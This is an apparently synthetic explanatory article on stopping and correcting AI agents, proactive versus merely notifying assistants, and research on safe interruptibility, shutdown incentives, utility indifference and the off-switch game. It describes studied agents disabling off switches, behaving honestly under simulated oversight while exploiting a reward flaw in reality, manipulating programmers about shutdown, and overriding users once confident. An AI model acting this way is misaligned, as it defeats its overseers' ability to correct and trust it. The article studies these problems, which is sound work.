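# Stopping AI Agents, and Telling Useful Initiative from Mere Notification

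## What do stopping, notifying and taking initiative mean for an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI model that software runs in a loop and supplies with tools, so that it can do things outside the conversation, such as edit a file, send an email or buy a ticket. The model is now usually a large language model, a program that generates text. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for a new message after each reply, an agent can work for hours on one request, and some agents start work that nobody requested. Users therefore want to know whether they can halt or redirect an agent while it runs, and whether what it does unasked helps them or only takes up their attention.

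The second question predates language models. In 1999 Eric Horvitz suggested that an interactive system should weigh the benefit of acting for the user against the disruption to their work and the benefit of leaving them in control. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (Bui and Evangelopoulos, 2026) bases its account of coding agents on his proposal. Researchers now use "interruption" both for a user interrupting an agent's task, in work on stopping agents, and for an agent interrupting a user's task, in work on unprompted help.

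For example, an assistant that monitors a user's mail and calendar might find an email saying that the airline has cancelled tomorrow's flight. The user has not seen the email or asked the assistant to do anything. The assistant could stay silent, ask whether the trip is still on, or tell the user that the flight is cancelled. It could also hold a seat on another flight, which commits the user to little, or rebook, which spends money and may be hard to reverse.

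### The loop, and where a person can break in

Suppose first that the user has read the airline's email and types a request to get onto another flight. The agent then follows a cycle that *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The software assembles a prompt from the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of the available tools. The model then produces either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a search for flights. If it requests a tool call, the software carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle may repeat hundreds of times before the model produces a message instead of another call and control returns to the user. Bolin calls everything from the request to the final message one turn.

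Engineers call the software around the model the harness. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, describes the harness as the layer that provides the tools and manages what the model sees. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) adds memory and permissions to its duties. The distinction between model and harness matters for control because a model on its own only produces text. If the model writes an order to an airline, the harness is what sends it, so the harness can also withhold it.

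A person can therefore intervene at several points. The harness can stop the model while it is generating, before that step has any outside effect. It can hold a tool call until the user approves it. For example, Claude Code in Manual mode asks before it edits files or runs shell commands. The harness can also cancel a call in progress, or let the agent continue and add the user's new message to the prompt before the next model query.

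### Stopping, pausing and correcting

A stop is a command or mechanism that ends the agent's activity, whereas a correction is a message that changes the task while the agent is working. OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, which documents the interface between Codex and the programs that drive it, describes a separate command for each. The stop command requests cancellation of the running turn, which then ends with the status "interrupted". The correction command adds the user's words to the running turn without ending it.

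Claude Code's keyboard controls have the same distinction between stopping the agent and sending it a message. Pressing Escape stops the agent immediately and cancels the running tool call. If the user had already queued more messages, though, the harness sends those next, and work may resume straight away. If the user types a correction without pressing Escape, the model reads it after the running tool calls finish and before its next step.

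That wait is harmless while the agent is searching for flights, but less so during the purchase. If a user sees the assistant buying the wrong ticket and types "not the early one", the model will read the correction after the purchase has gone through. Pressing Escape is better, but it may also come too late, since cancelling a call at the user's end does not recall an order that the airline has already received. Anthropic describes the same limit more generally, saying that Claude Code can restore files from copies it saves before each edit but cannot do this for actions on remote systems such as databases.

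Stopping an agent does not reverse what it has already done, and can leave the user worse off than stopping a minute earlier or later. For example, an assistant changing a booking may obey a stop command after it has cancelled the old booking but before it has made a new one, which leaves the user without a ticket. Engineers want halted work to end in a safe state, in which it does no further harm and somebody can resume or undo it.

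Corrections come in more than one kind. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, distinguish three in their work on agents that operate websites:

- an addition supplies a new requirement ("it has to be an aisle seat");
- a revision replaces something the user got wrong ("Friday, not Thursday");
- a retraction drops a requirement ("it needn't be direct after all").

None of these resets the agent or the website, so whatever the agent did before the message arrived remains in place, and it has to work out which of those steps still serve the new request. For example, if the agent has selected a seat on a Thursday flight and the user changes the day to Friday, the Thursday seat is still selected.

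A correction also depends on how the model responds to the new text in its prompt. A stop in the harness works regardless of what the model does, provided that the harness controls everything the agent has started.

A pause is a stop that is meant to be temporary. A user can pause an agent, or a developer can build in a pause before a step that a person should review. LangChain documents the second kind for LangGraph, its framework for building agents. When the program reaches the chosen point, it saves its state and waits indefinitely until someone resumes it. Developers commonly use this to ask for approval before a critical action, which the person can approve, reject or edit.

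The trouble comes when an agent resumes after a pause. LangGraph reruns the current step of the program from the beginning, not from the line where it paused, so anything the step did before the pause happens again. A step that holds a seat and then asks for approval could end up holding two. LangChain therefore advises developers to put such actions after the pause or make them safe to repeat. It also warns that conditions change during a long wait, and tells developers to check prices and stock again before acting. After a flight is cancelled, for example, the other passengers have received the same email, and the previous night's fare may be out of date by the time the user approves it at breakfast.

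### Acting unsupervised and acting unasked

Suppose instead that the airline's cancellation email arrives and the user hasn't asked the assistant to do anything. Bui and Evangelopoulos separate two properties that people often blur when they call an agent that acts in this situation "autonomous". They use autonomy for the ability to act without supervision, and proactivity for deciding whether and when to act without an explicit prompt. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) also treats the two as independent. An agent told to "book me the cheapest replacement and don't check with me" has a good deal of autonomy and no proactivity. An assistant that reports the cancellation unprompted and then waits for instructions is proactive but has hardly any autonomy. One that rebooks the flight unprompted while the user sleeps has both.

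*The New Social Image* (2026), a paper on how AI at work affects the way people see themselves and their colleagues, cites a scheme that uses the words differently, placing reactive, proactive and autonomous systems on a single continuum. A reactive system waits for input, a proactive one takes preemptive steps, and an autonomous one acts without prior confirmation. This makes autonomy seem like a greater degree of proactivity, which doesn't fit the agent whose user asked for the cheapest replacement and wanted no further questions. That agent needs no confirmation, which puts it at the top of the scale, yet it began work only because someone told it to. Oh and colleagues avoid the problem by describing what prompts an agent to look for work (a user's request, an outside event or a review of its own) separately from how far it then goes (prepare, suggest or execute).

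An agent that speaks first is not necessarily proactive either. A reminder the user set last week to check in for tomorrow's flight goes off without a new request, but the user already chose its time and content, so the agent has nothing left to decide. Tang and colleagues exclude such timers from proactive behaviour for this reason. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) gives the similar example of a thermostat, which responds without a command when the temperature crosses a threshold but doesn't decide whether, when or how to act.

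An agent that runs on a schedule has more room to decide. If the assistant summarizes the mailbox every morning at seven, the model selects and ranks what to mention, but the user's rule still sets the time. If the airline emails about the cancellation at 7:05, the summary won't mention it until the next morning, after the flight would have left. A rule that starts the agent whenever the airline sends an email is faster, but someone still has to foresee that such an email would matter. Bui and Evangelopoulos classify both arrangements as Scheduled, the level above Reactive agents, which run only when prompted. At their third level, Situation-Aware, an agent follows events continuously, weighs the benefit of speaking up against the disruption to the user, can choose to stay silent, and adjusts to how that user responds.

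Product names do not follow this scheme. Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide to setting up repeated work for Claude Code, uses "proactive loop" for a loop that an event or a schedule starts with no person present. Bui and Evangelopoulos class Claude Code's routines, which these loops run on, as Scheduled. On a product page, "proactive" may therefore mean only that nobody typed a prompt to start the work.

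Some systems are hard to classify. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents, runs its model on a timer, by default every 30 minutes, to look for anything that needs attention, such as urgent mail or a meeting to prepare for. The model either writes an alert or returns a fixed phrase meaning that all is well, which the software hides from the user by default. The model therefore decides whether to report something, but not when to check. The user can also limit the checks to certain hours. If those hours end at 10 p.m. and an airline writes at 11, the user hears nothing until morning because the model never ran, not because it chose to stay quiet. Silence in the useful sense is an agent's choice not to step in now, which leaves it free to step in later.

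### The five options

The assistant's options for the flight roughly match the categories researchers use. Tang and colleagues describe four modes of intervention. Bui and Evangelopoulos, writing about software developers, describe four actions, none of which changes anything without review. The most ambitious is a draft, such as a proposed code change.

| What the assistant does | Tang and colleagues | Bui and Evangelopoulos | What changes outside the conversation |
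|---|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | silent | stay silent | nothing |
| Asks whether the trip is still on | ask | question | nothing |
| Reports that the flight is off | assist | notify | nothing |
| Holds a seat on another flight | act | no equivalent | the airline sets a seat aside |
| Rebooks | act | no equivalent | the user has a new ticket and has paid for it |

The assistant can also look up the alternatives and keep them ready without showing them, which Oh and colleagues call preparing. The user can't distinguish this from silence until they ask.

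A message that only reports the flight's cancellation is a notification, meaning an unprompted message that draws the user's attention and leaves the work to the user. Initiative is, roughly, an unprompted step that the agent chose to take when it could have stayed silent, and that on balance helps the user's goal. Doing more than notifying doesn't always count as initiative. If the user had already decided to take the train, rebooking the flight would leave them with a bill and a refund to claim, and the message alone would have been better.

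An action's usefulness also doesn't give the agent permission to take it. A user who gives an assistant access to a mailbox has not allowed it to spend money. Tang and colleagues keep authorization, the permission a user has given for a kind of action, in a record separate from the agent's estimate of what the user wants. Only a verified act of consent, a change of scope or a withdrawal alters the record. If a user has accepted the agent's last five flight suggestions, the agent has evidence of their taste in flights but is still not authorized to buy the sixth.

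### Where the two questions meet

When someone types a request, somebody is probably waiting for the result and may be watching, and the request gives some idea of when the job is finished. These help a person who may need to stop the agent, and unrequested work can lack both. In Anthropic's guide, each task in a proactive loop ends when it meets its goal, but the routine that keeps starting these tasks runs until someone turns it off. The guide also suggests a setting in which the routine doesn't stop to ask for permission. Instead, software classifies actions as risky or safe and blocks the risky ones. A loop on the user's own computer can be stopped by accident, because it ends when the computer goes off, but Anthropic offers to move it to the cloud, where it would keep running.

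The hours that suit unrequested work are also hours when nobody is watching the agent. Oh and colleagues recommend doing some of this work in "sleep time", the inactive stretches of a user's day, when the agent does not compete with the user for computing power or attention. In one of their examples, the agent prepares a flight rebooking overnight and books it only after the user approves in the morning. A cautious designer would put the pause there, just before the step that is hardest to undo. But if the last flight that would get the user there leaves at seven and the user wakes at eight, the agent must either wait and let the user miss the trip or spend money the user never agreed to spend.

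## Can an agent learn a task without learning to avoid being interrupted?

A user who stops an agent is usually thinking about the current task. But if the agent is still learning, the stop also becomes part of its training, and the agent may learn to avoid situations in which people stop it. Researchers have studied this mainly in reinforcement learning, where an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring more reward over time. At each step the agent is in some state, such as a position in a warehouse, and its policy determines which action it takes. Later rewards count for less than immediate ones. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% of its value, and a reward two steps away for 81%.

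*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the problem with a warehouse robot. The robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, which is the more important job. But it rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Carrying boxes therefore earns 0.5 on average, and a robot that learns from the rewards it receives will stay indoors and sort. Interruptions meant only to keep the robot dry have trained it to neglect the more important job, even though the designer set the right rewards. If the robot could disable its off switch, the same rewards would give it an incentive to do so.

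### An interruption as a change of policy

Orseau and Armstrong's solution begins by treating an interruption as a temporary override of the agent's policy, rather than as part of its environment. During an interruption, the agent follows a different policy, such as "stand still" or "step back from the edge", and afterwards it returns to its own.

Their scheme has three parts. The initiation function, I, is 1 when the agent should be interrupted, for example because a supervisor has pressed a button, and 0 when it shouldn't (values in between are possible). The interruption policy specifies what the agent does while interrupted. The third part, θ, is the probability that the agent obeys once the signal has arrived. At each step, the agent follows the interruption policy with probability θ × I and its own policy with probability 1 − θ × I.

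An agent that halts every time it enters a certain corridor never finds out what lies at the other end, so it can't learn whether the corridor was worth entering. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the stop button fail sometimes. They start θ, the probability that the agent obeys a stop signal, at a lower value and raise it towards 1, so that the agent can explore early on and eventually obeys practically every signal.

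They call an agent safely interruptible if, for any initiation function and any interruption policy, some schedule of this kind still lets it learn the policy that would be best if nobody interrupted it again. That policy differs from the one that earns the most while the interruptions continue, which in the warehouse is to stay indoors. The definition concerns what the agent learns in the long run, so interruptions may distort its behaviour for a while.

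### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning and Sarsa are standard algorithms that estimate Q(s, a), the total discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step, both move the old estimate slightly towards the target r + γQ(s′, a′), where r is the reward just received, γ is the discount, and s′ is the next state. They differ only in which action a′ they use in the next state.

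Suppose a robot at a junction can either take a detour worth 6 or enter a corridor, which gives no immediate reward. From inside the corridor, continuing to the goal is worth 10, but half the time a supervisor forces the robot to halt, which is worth 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

| Algorithm | Target | Value of the direct route | Route learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) of any available action | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | direct |
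| Sarsa | r + γ × Q(s′, a′) for the action the robot actually takes next | 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0) = 4.5 | detour |
| Safe Sarsa | r + γ × Q(s′, a′) for an action drawn from the robot's own policy | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | direct |

Sarsa updates its estimates using the action the robot takes next, and half the time that action is the forced halt. The halts therefore lower its estimate for the direct route, and once they occur more than a third of the time, the detour has the higher estimate. Q-learning uses the best available action, whether or not the robot takes it. From the halts it learns, correctly, that halting in the corridor is worth 0, and its estimate for continuing stays at 10. Orseau and Armstrong's fix, Safe Sarsa, uses a next action drawn from the robot's own policy and ignores the override. As that policy comes to favour continuing, the estimate for the direct route approaches 9.

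Q-learning's estimate incorrectly predicts what the robot will earn. While the halts continue, the robot earns an average of 4.5 on the direct route but would earn 6 on the detour. Designers who want safe interruptibility have to accept this loss, because the agent could recover it only by avoiding its supervisor.

### The off-switch test and its sequel

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, turned the corridor example into an experiment. In a small grid, an agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one for every step. On the way, it must cross a tile that, half the time, holds it in place until the episode (a single run of the task) ends. The agent can first step on a button that disables this mechanism, but this takes a longer path. Pressing the button earns more reward on average, but a second score, hidden from the agent, counts reward only from uninterrupted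 episodes and so favours the short path.

The team trained two neural-network agents. A2C, a policy-gradient method that adjusts the policy directly, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an extension of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicted, but only after a change to its code. When an interruption replaced the agent's chosen move, "left", with "up", the program had to record "up". If it had recorded "left", the algorithm would have learned that moving left from that tile often leads nowhere, and would again have treated the interruption as part of the environment.

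Leike and colleagues attributed the difference to whether an algorithm is off-policy or on-policy. Q-learning is off-policy, meaning that it can learn about one policy while following another, whereas Sarsa and A2C are on-policy and learn about the policy they follow. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) gave a counterexample. A variant of Sarsa with the same update as Safe Sarsa is on-policy, yet it converges to the same values as Q-learning. They concluded that the difference depends on the objective an algorithm satisfies in the long run. When they repeated the off-switch test, Q-learning and the modified Sarsa generally left the switch alone, although individual runs of the modified Sarsa fluctuated. Ordinary Sarsa disabled it, and so did an evolutionary method, which searches for whatever policy earns the most reward.

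In another of their experiments, the agent could do a task either in reality or in a simulation. In reality, finishing the task honestly gave a reward of 2, and exploiting a flaw in the reward gave 3. In the simulation, the same choices gave 0 and 1. If the agent chose the real task, a supervisor first ran its policy in the simulation, and if the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task with a penalty of 3. Q-learning kept choosing the real task and exploiting the flaw, and the supervisor kept catching it. Ordinary Sarsa learned to choose the simulated task, where it could exploit the flaw without oversight. The evolutionary method learned to behave honestly in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality, which earned the full 3. Each algorithm learned the same behaviour in all 100 training runs. Langlois and Everitt say the Q-learner is arguably preferable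 despite its poor reward, because it makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

Ignoring overrides has a drawback, though. In a third environment, the agent could get a small reward by drinking whisky, after which many of its moves became random. The algorithms that left the off switch alone also drank the whisky, because they treated both the supervisor and the whisky as things that replaced their chosen actions. A designer can get the right behaviour in both cases, but has to decide in advance which changes to the agent's actions the program records as overrides and which as part of the world.

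### Several learners

A safely interruptible algorithm may stop being safe when other agents are learning nearby. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars down, but he doesn't dare brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car earns more for arriving quickly than it loses for following too closely, so it learns to tailgate. Adam's brakes still work, but he's afraid to use them, even on a snowy road where he needs to. Bob never touched the controls, so his car learned this from Adam's interruptions.

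Since learners that adapt to one another may never settle on a best policy, El Mhamdi and colleagues changed the definition. They require that agents keep exploring and that interruptions not affect how an agent updates its estimates after a given state and action. Agents that observe one another's actions can meet this condition by keeping a separate estimate for every combination of actions. When a supervisor forces one agent to take an action, the other records the result under the combination that occurred, and Q-learning works as before.

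Agents that see only their own actions fail to keep interruptions from affecting what they learn. In the paper's proof, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward of 1 if their choices match. Interruptions force the first agent to choose 0 and the second to choose 1. Suppose the second agent currently prefers 1 and explores at random 20% of the time. Without interruptions, choosing 0 earns the first agent a reward about 10% of the time. If the second agent obeys 90% of interruptions, that falls to 1%, and the first agent cannot tell why.

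The remedy is to send every agent a signal whenever a supervisor has interrupted any of them, and to leave those steps out of training. Deleting data is risky in general, because an agent whose data lacked every step leading to a particular place would conclude that it couldn't get there. It is safe in this model because interruptions depend on the state and not on what the action leads to, so the remaining steps still show fairly what each action does. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved this for agents that store their estimates in tables, and left neural networks to later work.

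### What the guarantee depends on

In the corridor example, a halted robot is still in the corridor, and the program records the halt as an action taken there. In many real stops, however, someone switches the robot off and the episode ends. If the program records that ending as the result of entering the corridor, there is no next state from which Q-learning could use the value 10. Half the targets for the direct route are then 0 and half are 9, so the estimate settles at 4.5 and Q-learning takes the detour, as Sarsa does.

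*Interruptibility* (Yudkowsky, 2017), a wiki entry, treats the problem as one part of corrigibility, which is roughly an agent's willingness to let its makers correct it. It summarizes the remedy as updating the agent after an interruption as if it had received exactly the reward it expected. In the example, the program would count a halted run as earning the 10 that the robot expected from the corridor. Riedl and Harrison's *Enter the Matrix* (2017) proposes a more elaborate remedy, in which the interrupted agent continues in a simulation and keeps collecting rewards there. This requires a simulation good enough to stand in for the world, which is easier to build for a robot in a corridor than for an assistant with access to somebody's mail.

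The proof for Q-learning also assumes a finite number of states, each of which the agent can reach from any other, and requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. θ has to grow slowly to leave room for this exploration. Orseau and Armstrong prove that θ = 1 − c/√n is slow enough, where n is the number of visits to a state and c is a constant no greater than 1. If c is 1, an agent that has visited a state 100 times still disregards 10% of the interruption signals there, and after 10,000 visits it disregards 1%. A smaller constant makes the agent obedient sooner but leaves it fewer chances to explore. El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that schedules this slow guard against an operator who tries to interrupt at every step, and that a faster one may be enough in practice. Disregarding one signal in ten would still be too dangerous for a robot learning near a cliff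 edge, and a robot that falls off can't keep returning to the edge as the proof requires.

Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker version of the result for an idealized agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They offered it as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent must resist shutdown because shutdown reduces its expected reward. The proof shows that resistance isn't inevitable, but it doesn't provide a practical way to prevent it, because no computer could run this agent.

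An agent that acts as if nobody will interrupt it also has no reason to prepare for a stop. It might cancel a booking before securing the replacement, because it plans as if nothing could come between the two steps. Orseau and Armstrong left open a related case, in which the agent knows it will stop every night at 2 a.m. and should arrange its work so that the break does little harm. They thought this might require a completely different solution.

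### Why the result does not carry over to language models

Developers commonly use policy-gradient methods to train language models by reinforcement learning. These methods make an action more likely if the reward the agent actually received after it was above average, and less likely if it was below. If the robot at the junction has tried both routes equally often, its average return is 5.25. The detour returns 6 and the direct route 4.5, so training makes the detour more likely. Unlike Q-learning's target, the calculation doesn't replace the halt with the best available action. Leike and colleagues list policy-gradient methods among those that are not safely interruptible without modification, and A2C's behaviour in their test is consistent with that. Orseau and Armstrong had left open whether such methods could easily be made safely interruptible.

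Leaving halted runs out of the training data fixes the problem in the corridor, because the halts occur at random and the remaining runs show the direct route's full value of 9. But supervisors tend to step in when something is going wrong. If a supervisor halts a coding agent whenever it is about to damage a database, and the developer then discards those runs, the remaining runs will make careless work on databases look safe. Orseau and Armstrong warned that removing interrupted histories was likely to introduce another bias.

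*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower form of deletion. The team trained simulated drones with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, while a supervisor sometimes took over the steering. The training didn't reward or penalize the drone's policy for manoeuvres the supervisor chose. But the policy still learned from the steps before a takeover, and the estimates for those steps included rewards from during and after it. A policy could therefore learn to avoid places where supervisors intervene. Conrad and colleagues did not test for this, and their takeovers came at random times, which gave the drone little to avoid.

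A study of what happens when a drone regains control after a takeover found that an interruption can do harm even if the agent never learns to resist it. The drone's neural network carries a memory of earlier observations, and during a takeover that memory fills with the results of someone else's steering. In 15% of paired flights, a standard drone collided after regaining control, while the drone in an otherwise identical flight without the takeover did not. Resetting the memory when the drone regained control made collisions more frequent, because it also erased information about the surrounding traffic. When the networks received a signal showing that a supervisor had taken over, the figure fell to between 4% and 6%. The tests were mostly two-dimensional simulations, and the drones were not language models.

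Even a policy-gradient method that treated interruptions correctly would not meet the theory's other assumptions. A language-model agent's state includes the whole conversation and whatever the agent has changed outside it, so the same state hardly ever recurs, let alone infinitely often. The model has also learned from human writing, including stories about machines that refuse to be switched off, and might pick up a reluctance to stop that has nothing to do with lost reward. Pressing Escape during an ordinary session doesn't retrain the model, so it can influence later behaviour only if the developer trains on records of such sessions or the agent keeps notes.

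Recent work on language models studies other kinds of interruption. *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (2025) cites Orseau and Armstrong and builds on this line of research, but trains models to accept helpful interventions from a partner and resist misleading ones. That suits a discussion among equals, but a stop button has to work even when the agent thinks the person pressing it is mistaken. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) tests how models handle interruptions and changes in information while they reason. It proposes no new training method and leaves interruption-aware training to future research.

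*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to put shutdown and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, where the agent can't tamper with them. Like a stop in the harness, such a mechanism doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. But it doesn't remove a robot's incentive to take the detour, because the robot can avoid the corridor without touching its off switch.

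## Can an agent's goals be designed so that it accepts shutdown?

An agent that plans ahead can have a reason to avoid being interrupted, even if it has learned nothing from past interruptions. If it knows that somebody may switch it off, it can work out that it would usually achieve less of its goal if that happened. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot whose only goal is to deliver coffee has a reason to keep people away from its off switch, just as it has a reason to charge its battery, even if it doesn't fear death.

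Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, argued that an agent that maximizes expected utility has a reason to resist shutdown under almost any goal. Expected utility is the average of the numbers a utility function gives to possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Soares and colleagues wanted an agent with no reason to look for ways to mislead its programmers, and they doubted that penalties would achieve this. An agent that loses points for deception may still gain by misleading its programmers, so it has a reason to look for methods that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover.

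Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that the incentive is so general, because an agent may have several goals, one of which may be to respect what people want. Whether it gains by staying on then depends on its goals and how much weight each has. A request to shut down may also change the calculation. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something it finds on a walk than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent that would rather keep running might likewise stop when someone asks, because the request suggests that something is going wrong or because the agent cares about people's wishes.

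Thorstad also criticizes a mathematical argument by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about agents in situations that their training didn't cover. Some sets of rewards make shutting down the best choice in such a situation. For any of these sets, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for a state that the agent could keep returning to makes staying on the better choice, if the agent cares enough about the future. If training is equally likely to produce either set of rewards, the agent has at most an even chance of accepting shutdown, and each further state of this kind lowers the chance. Thorstad rejects the assumption that both sets are equally likely, since a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one either. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a similar objection to an earlier theorem by Alexander Turner and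 colleagues, arguing that what happens under most rearrangements of an agent's values reveals little about how that agent will behave.

These criticisms weaken the case that resistance is likely, but they don't give a designer a way to rule it out. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how to halt AI systems, Perez (2026) concludes that engineers have made real progress on resistance but still lack a robust solution.

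### Compensating the agent for being switched off

Soares and colleagues studied a simplified case in which the agent acts once, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent then acts again. They wanted a utility function that met five requirements:

- the agent shuts down if someone presses the button;
- it has no incentive to prevent a press;
- it has no incentive to cause one;
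- it builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too;
- otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

A simple approach is to give the agent its normal utility if nobody presses the shutdown button and a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the task is worth 10 and the programmers will press the button half the time. The agent can falsely reassure them, so that they press it only 10% of the time, or alarm them, so that they press it 90% of the time. Either action lowers the task's value by 1. The agent's expected utility then depends on the reward for shutting down.

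| Reward for shutting down | Leave the programmers alone | Reassure them falsely | Alarm them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.5 | 8.4 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |

If the reward for shutting down is 3, the agent accepts a loss to avoid shutdown. If the reward is 20, it accepts a loss to cause shutdown, and it might do real damage to alarm the programmers. A reward of 10 removes both incentives, but only while the task is worth 10. If the task turns out to be worth 15, the agent again gains by falsely reassuring the programmers, which yields 13.6, compared with 12.5 for leaving them alone.

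Soares and colleagues therefore examined utility indifference, a technique by Stuart Armstrong that recalculates the reward as the agent's prospects change. It adds a compensating term, f, to the utility of shutting down:

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a]

Here a is the agent's first action, U_N is its normal utility, U_S is its utility for shutting down, and E is the expected value. The first term is the utility the agent would expect if nobody pressed the button, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from the shutdown itself. The agent therefore expects the same amount, E[U_N | not pressed; a], whether or not anyone presses the button. In the example, that amount is 10 if it leaves the programmers alone and 9 if it manipulates them in either direction, so it leaves them alone. It still shuts down after a press, because f depends only on the first action and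 doesn't affect which second action is best.

But Soares and colleagues found that the technique fails when the agent builds other machines. Suppose it is writing software for construction machinery, and making the machines obey a stop command would take an extra minute. That minute is wasted if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, machines that keep running might do great harm, but the agent's compensation rises enough to offset it. So the agent leaves out the stop command, however bad the harm would be. It behaves as it would if nobody could press the button, so it has no more reason to prepare for a stop than a safely interruptible agent has.

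The compensation also gives the agent a reason to manipulate its own button. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent gets 10 or nothing, so that waiting for the result has an expected utility of 5. The agent could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility without a press would be 10, and the compensation would give the agent the same amount after tails. The arm therefore raises the agent's expected utility from 5 to 10 without changing the coin's odds. An agent that couldn't reach its button might do something destructive after bad news so that the programmers would press it.

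Soares and colleagues suggested that the agent might avoid the problem with the coin by calculating what it would have received if the button had stayed up and the coin had landed the same way. Tails would then still be worth nothing, so the agent would gain nothing from the arm. They thought the problem with the machinery would be harder to fix, because the compensation itself causes it. In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Everitt proved that utility indifference can make an agent follow shutdown instructions, but their proof assumes, among other things, that the agent can still obey no matter what it did earlier. The construction software doesn't meet that condition. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a modification that can be applied to any goal and is meant to satisfy the other four requirements, with an extension for newly built agents.

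Even with a perfect compensating term, the designer would still have to define shutdown, because reaching a safe state can take work. If an agent is halfway through constructing a building, for example, dismantling it safely might take days, and part of the agent would have to keep running during that time.

### Deferring to a person who knows better

Utility indifference is meant to make an agent indifferent to its off switch, whereas *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) looks for a reason an agent would want the switch to work. The agent in the paper tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the agent off.

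Suppose an assistant is considering rebooking a flight. It thinks the change would be worth +10 to the user with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and it expects the user to know which. Its options are worth:

- acting: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2;
- switching itself off: 0;
- deferring: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Deferring is best because the user allows the rebooking only if it would help. The general proof follows the same reasoning. Let U be the action's value to the human. Acting is worth E[U] on average, and switching off is worth 0. A rational human allows the action only when U is positive, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, deferring is worth at least as much on average as acting or switching off. It is worth more than both if the agent thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

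The agent gains from the user's judgement, not from the existence of a switch. If a random process switched it off half the time, deferring would be worth only 1, and the agent would do better to act. Real users fall somewhere between the two cases. If the user makes the wrong choice at rate e, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e,

so acting becomes the better choice once e passes 0.4.

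The same calculation shows that the agent tolerates fewer user errors as it becomes more certain. If p is the probability that the rebooking is good, acting is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10p − 10e. Acting is worth more when e is greater than 1 − p, the agent's estimate of the chance that it is wrong. At 60% confidence the agent defers to a user who errs up to 40% of the time, but at 99% it overrides anyone who errs more than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an agent that is completely certain has an incentive to keep its off switch available only if the human never makes a mistake. An agent that defers at first may therefore stop deferring as it learns more about the user.

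Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reply that an agent sometimes shouldn't defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't let the child switch it off. They advise designers to make an agent's uncertainty match what it knows, because an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. In their simulations, making the agent more uncertain than the evidence warranted strengthened its incentive to defer but reduced its value to the human, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

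They also considered people who make mistakes mainly when little is at stake. If the agent's beliefs about U form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the agent's next best option is

σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, π′ is how fast that probability rises with U, and C is the event that the human overrules the agent's best guess. The first term is large when the agent is unsure and the human's choices closely follow U. The second term is what the agent would lose if the human's corrections were random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the solution to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error and found that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics.

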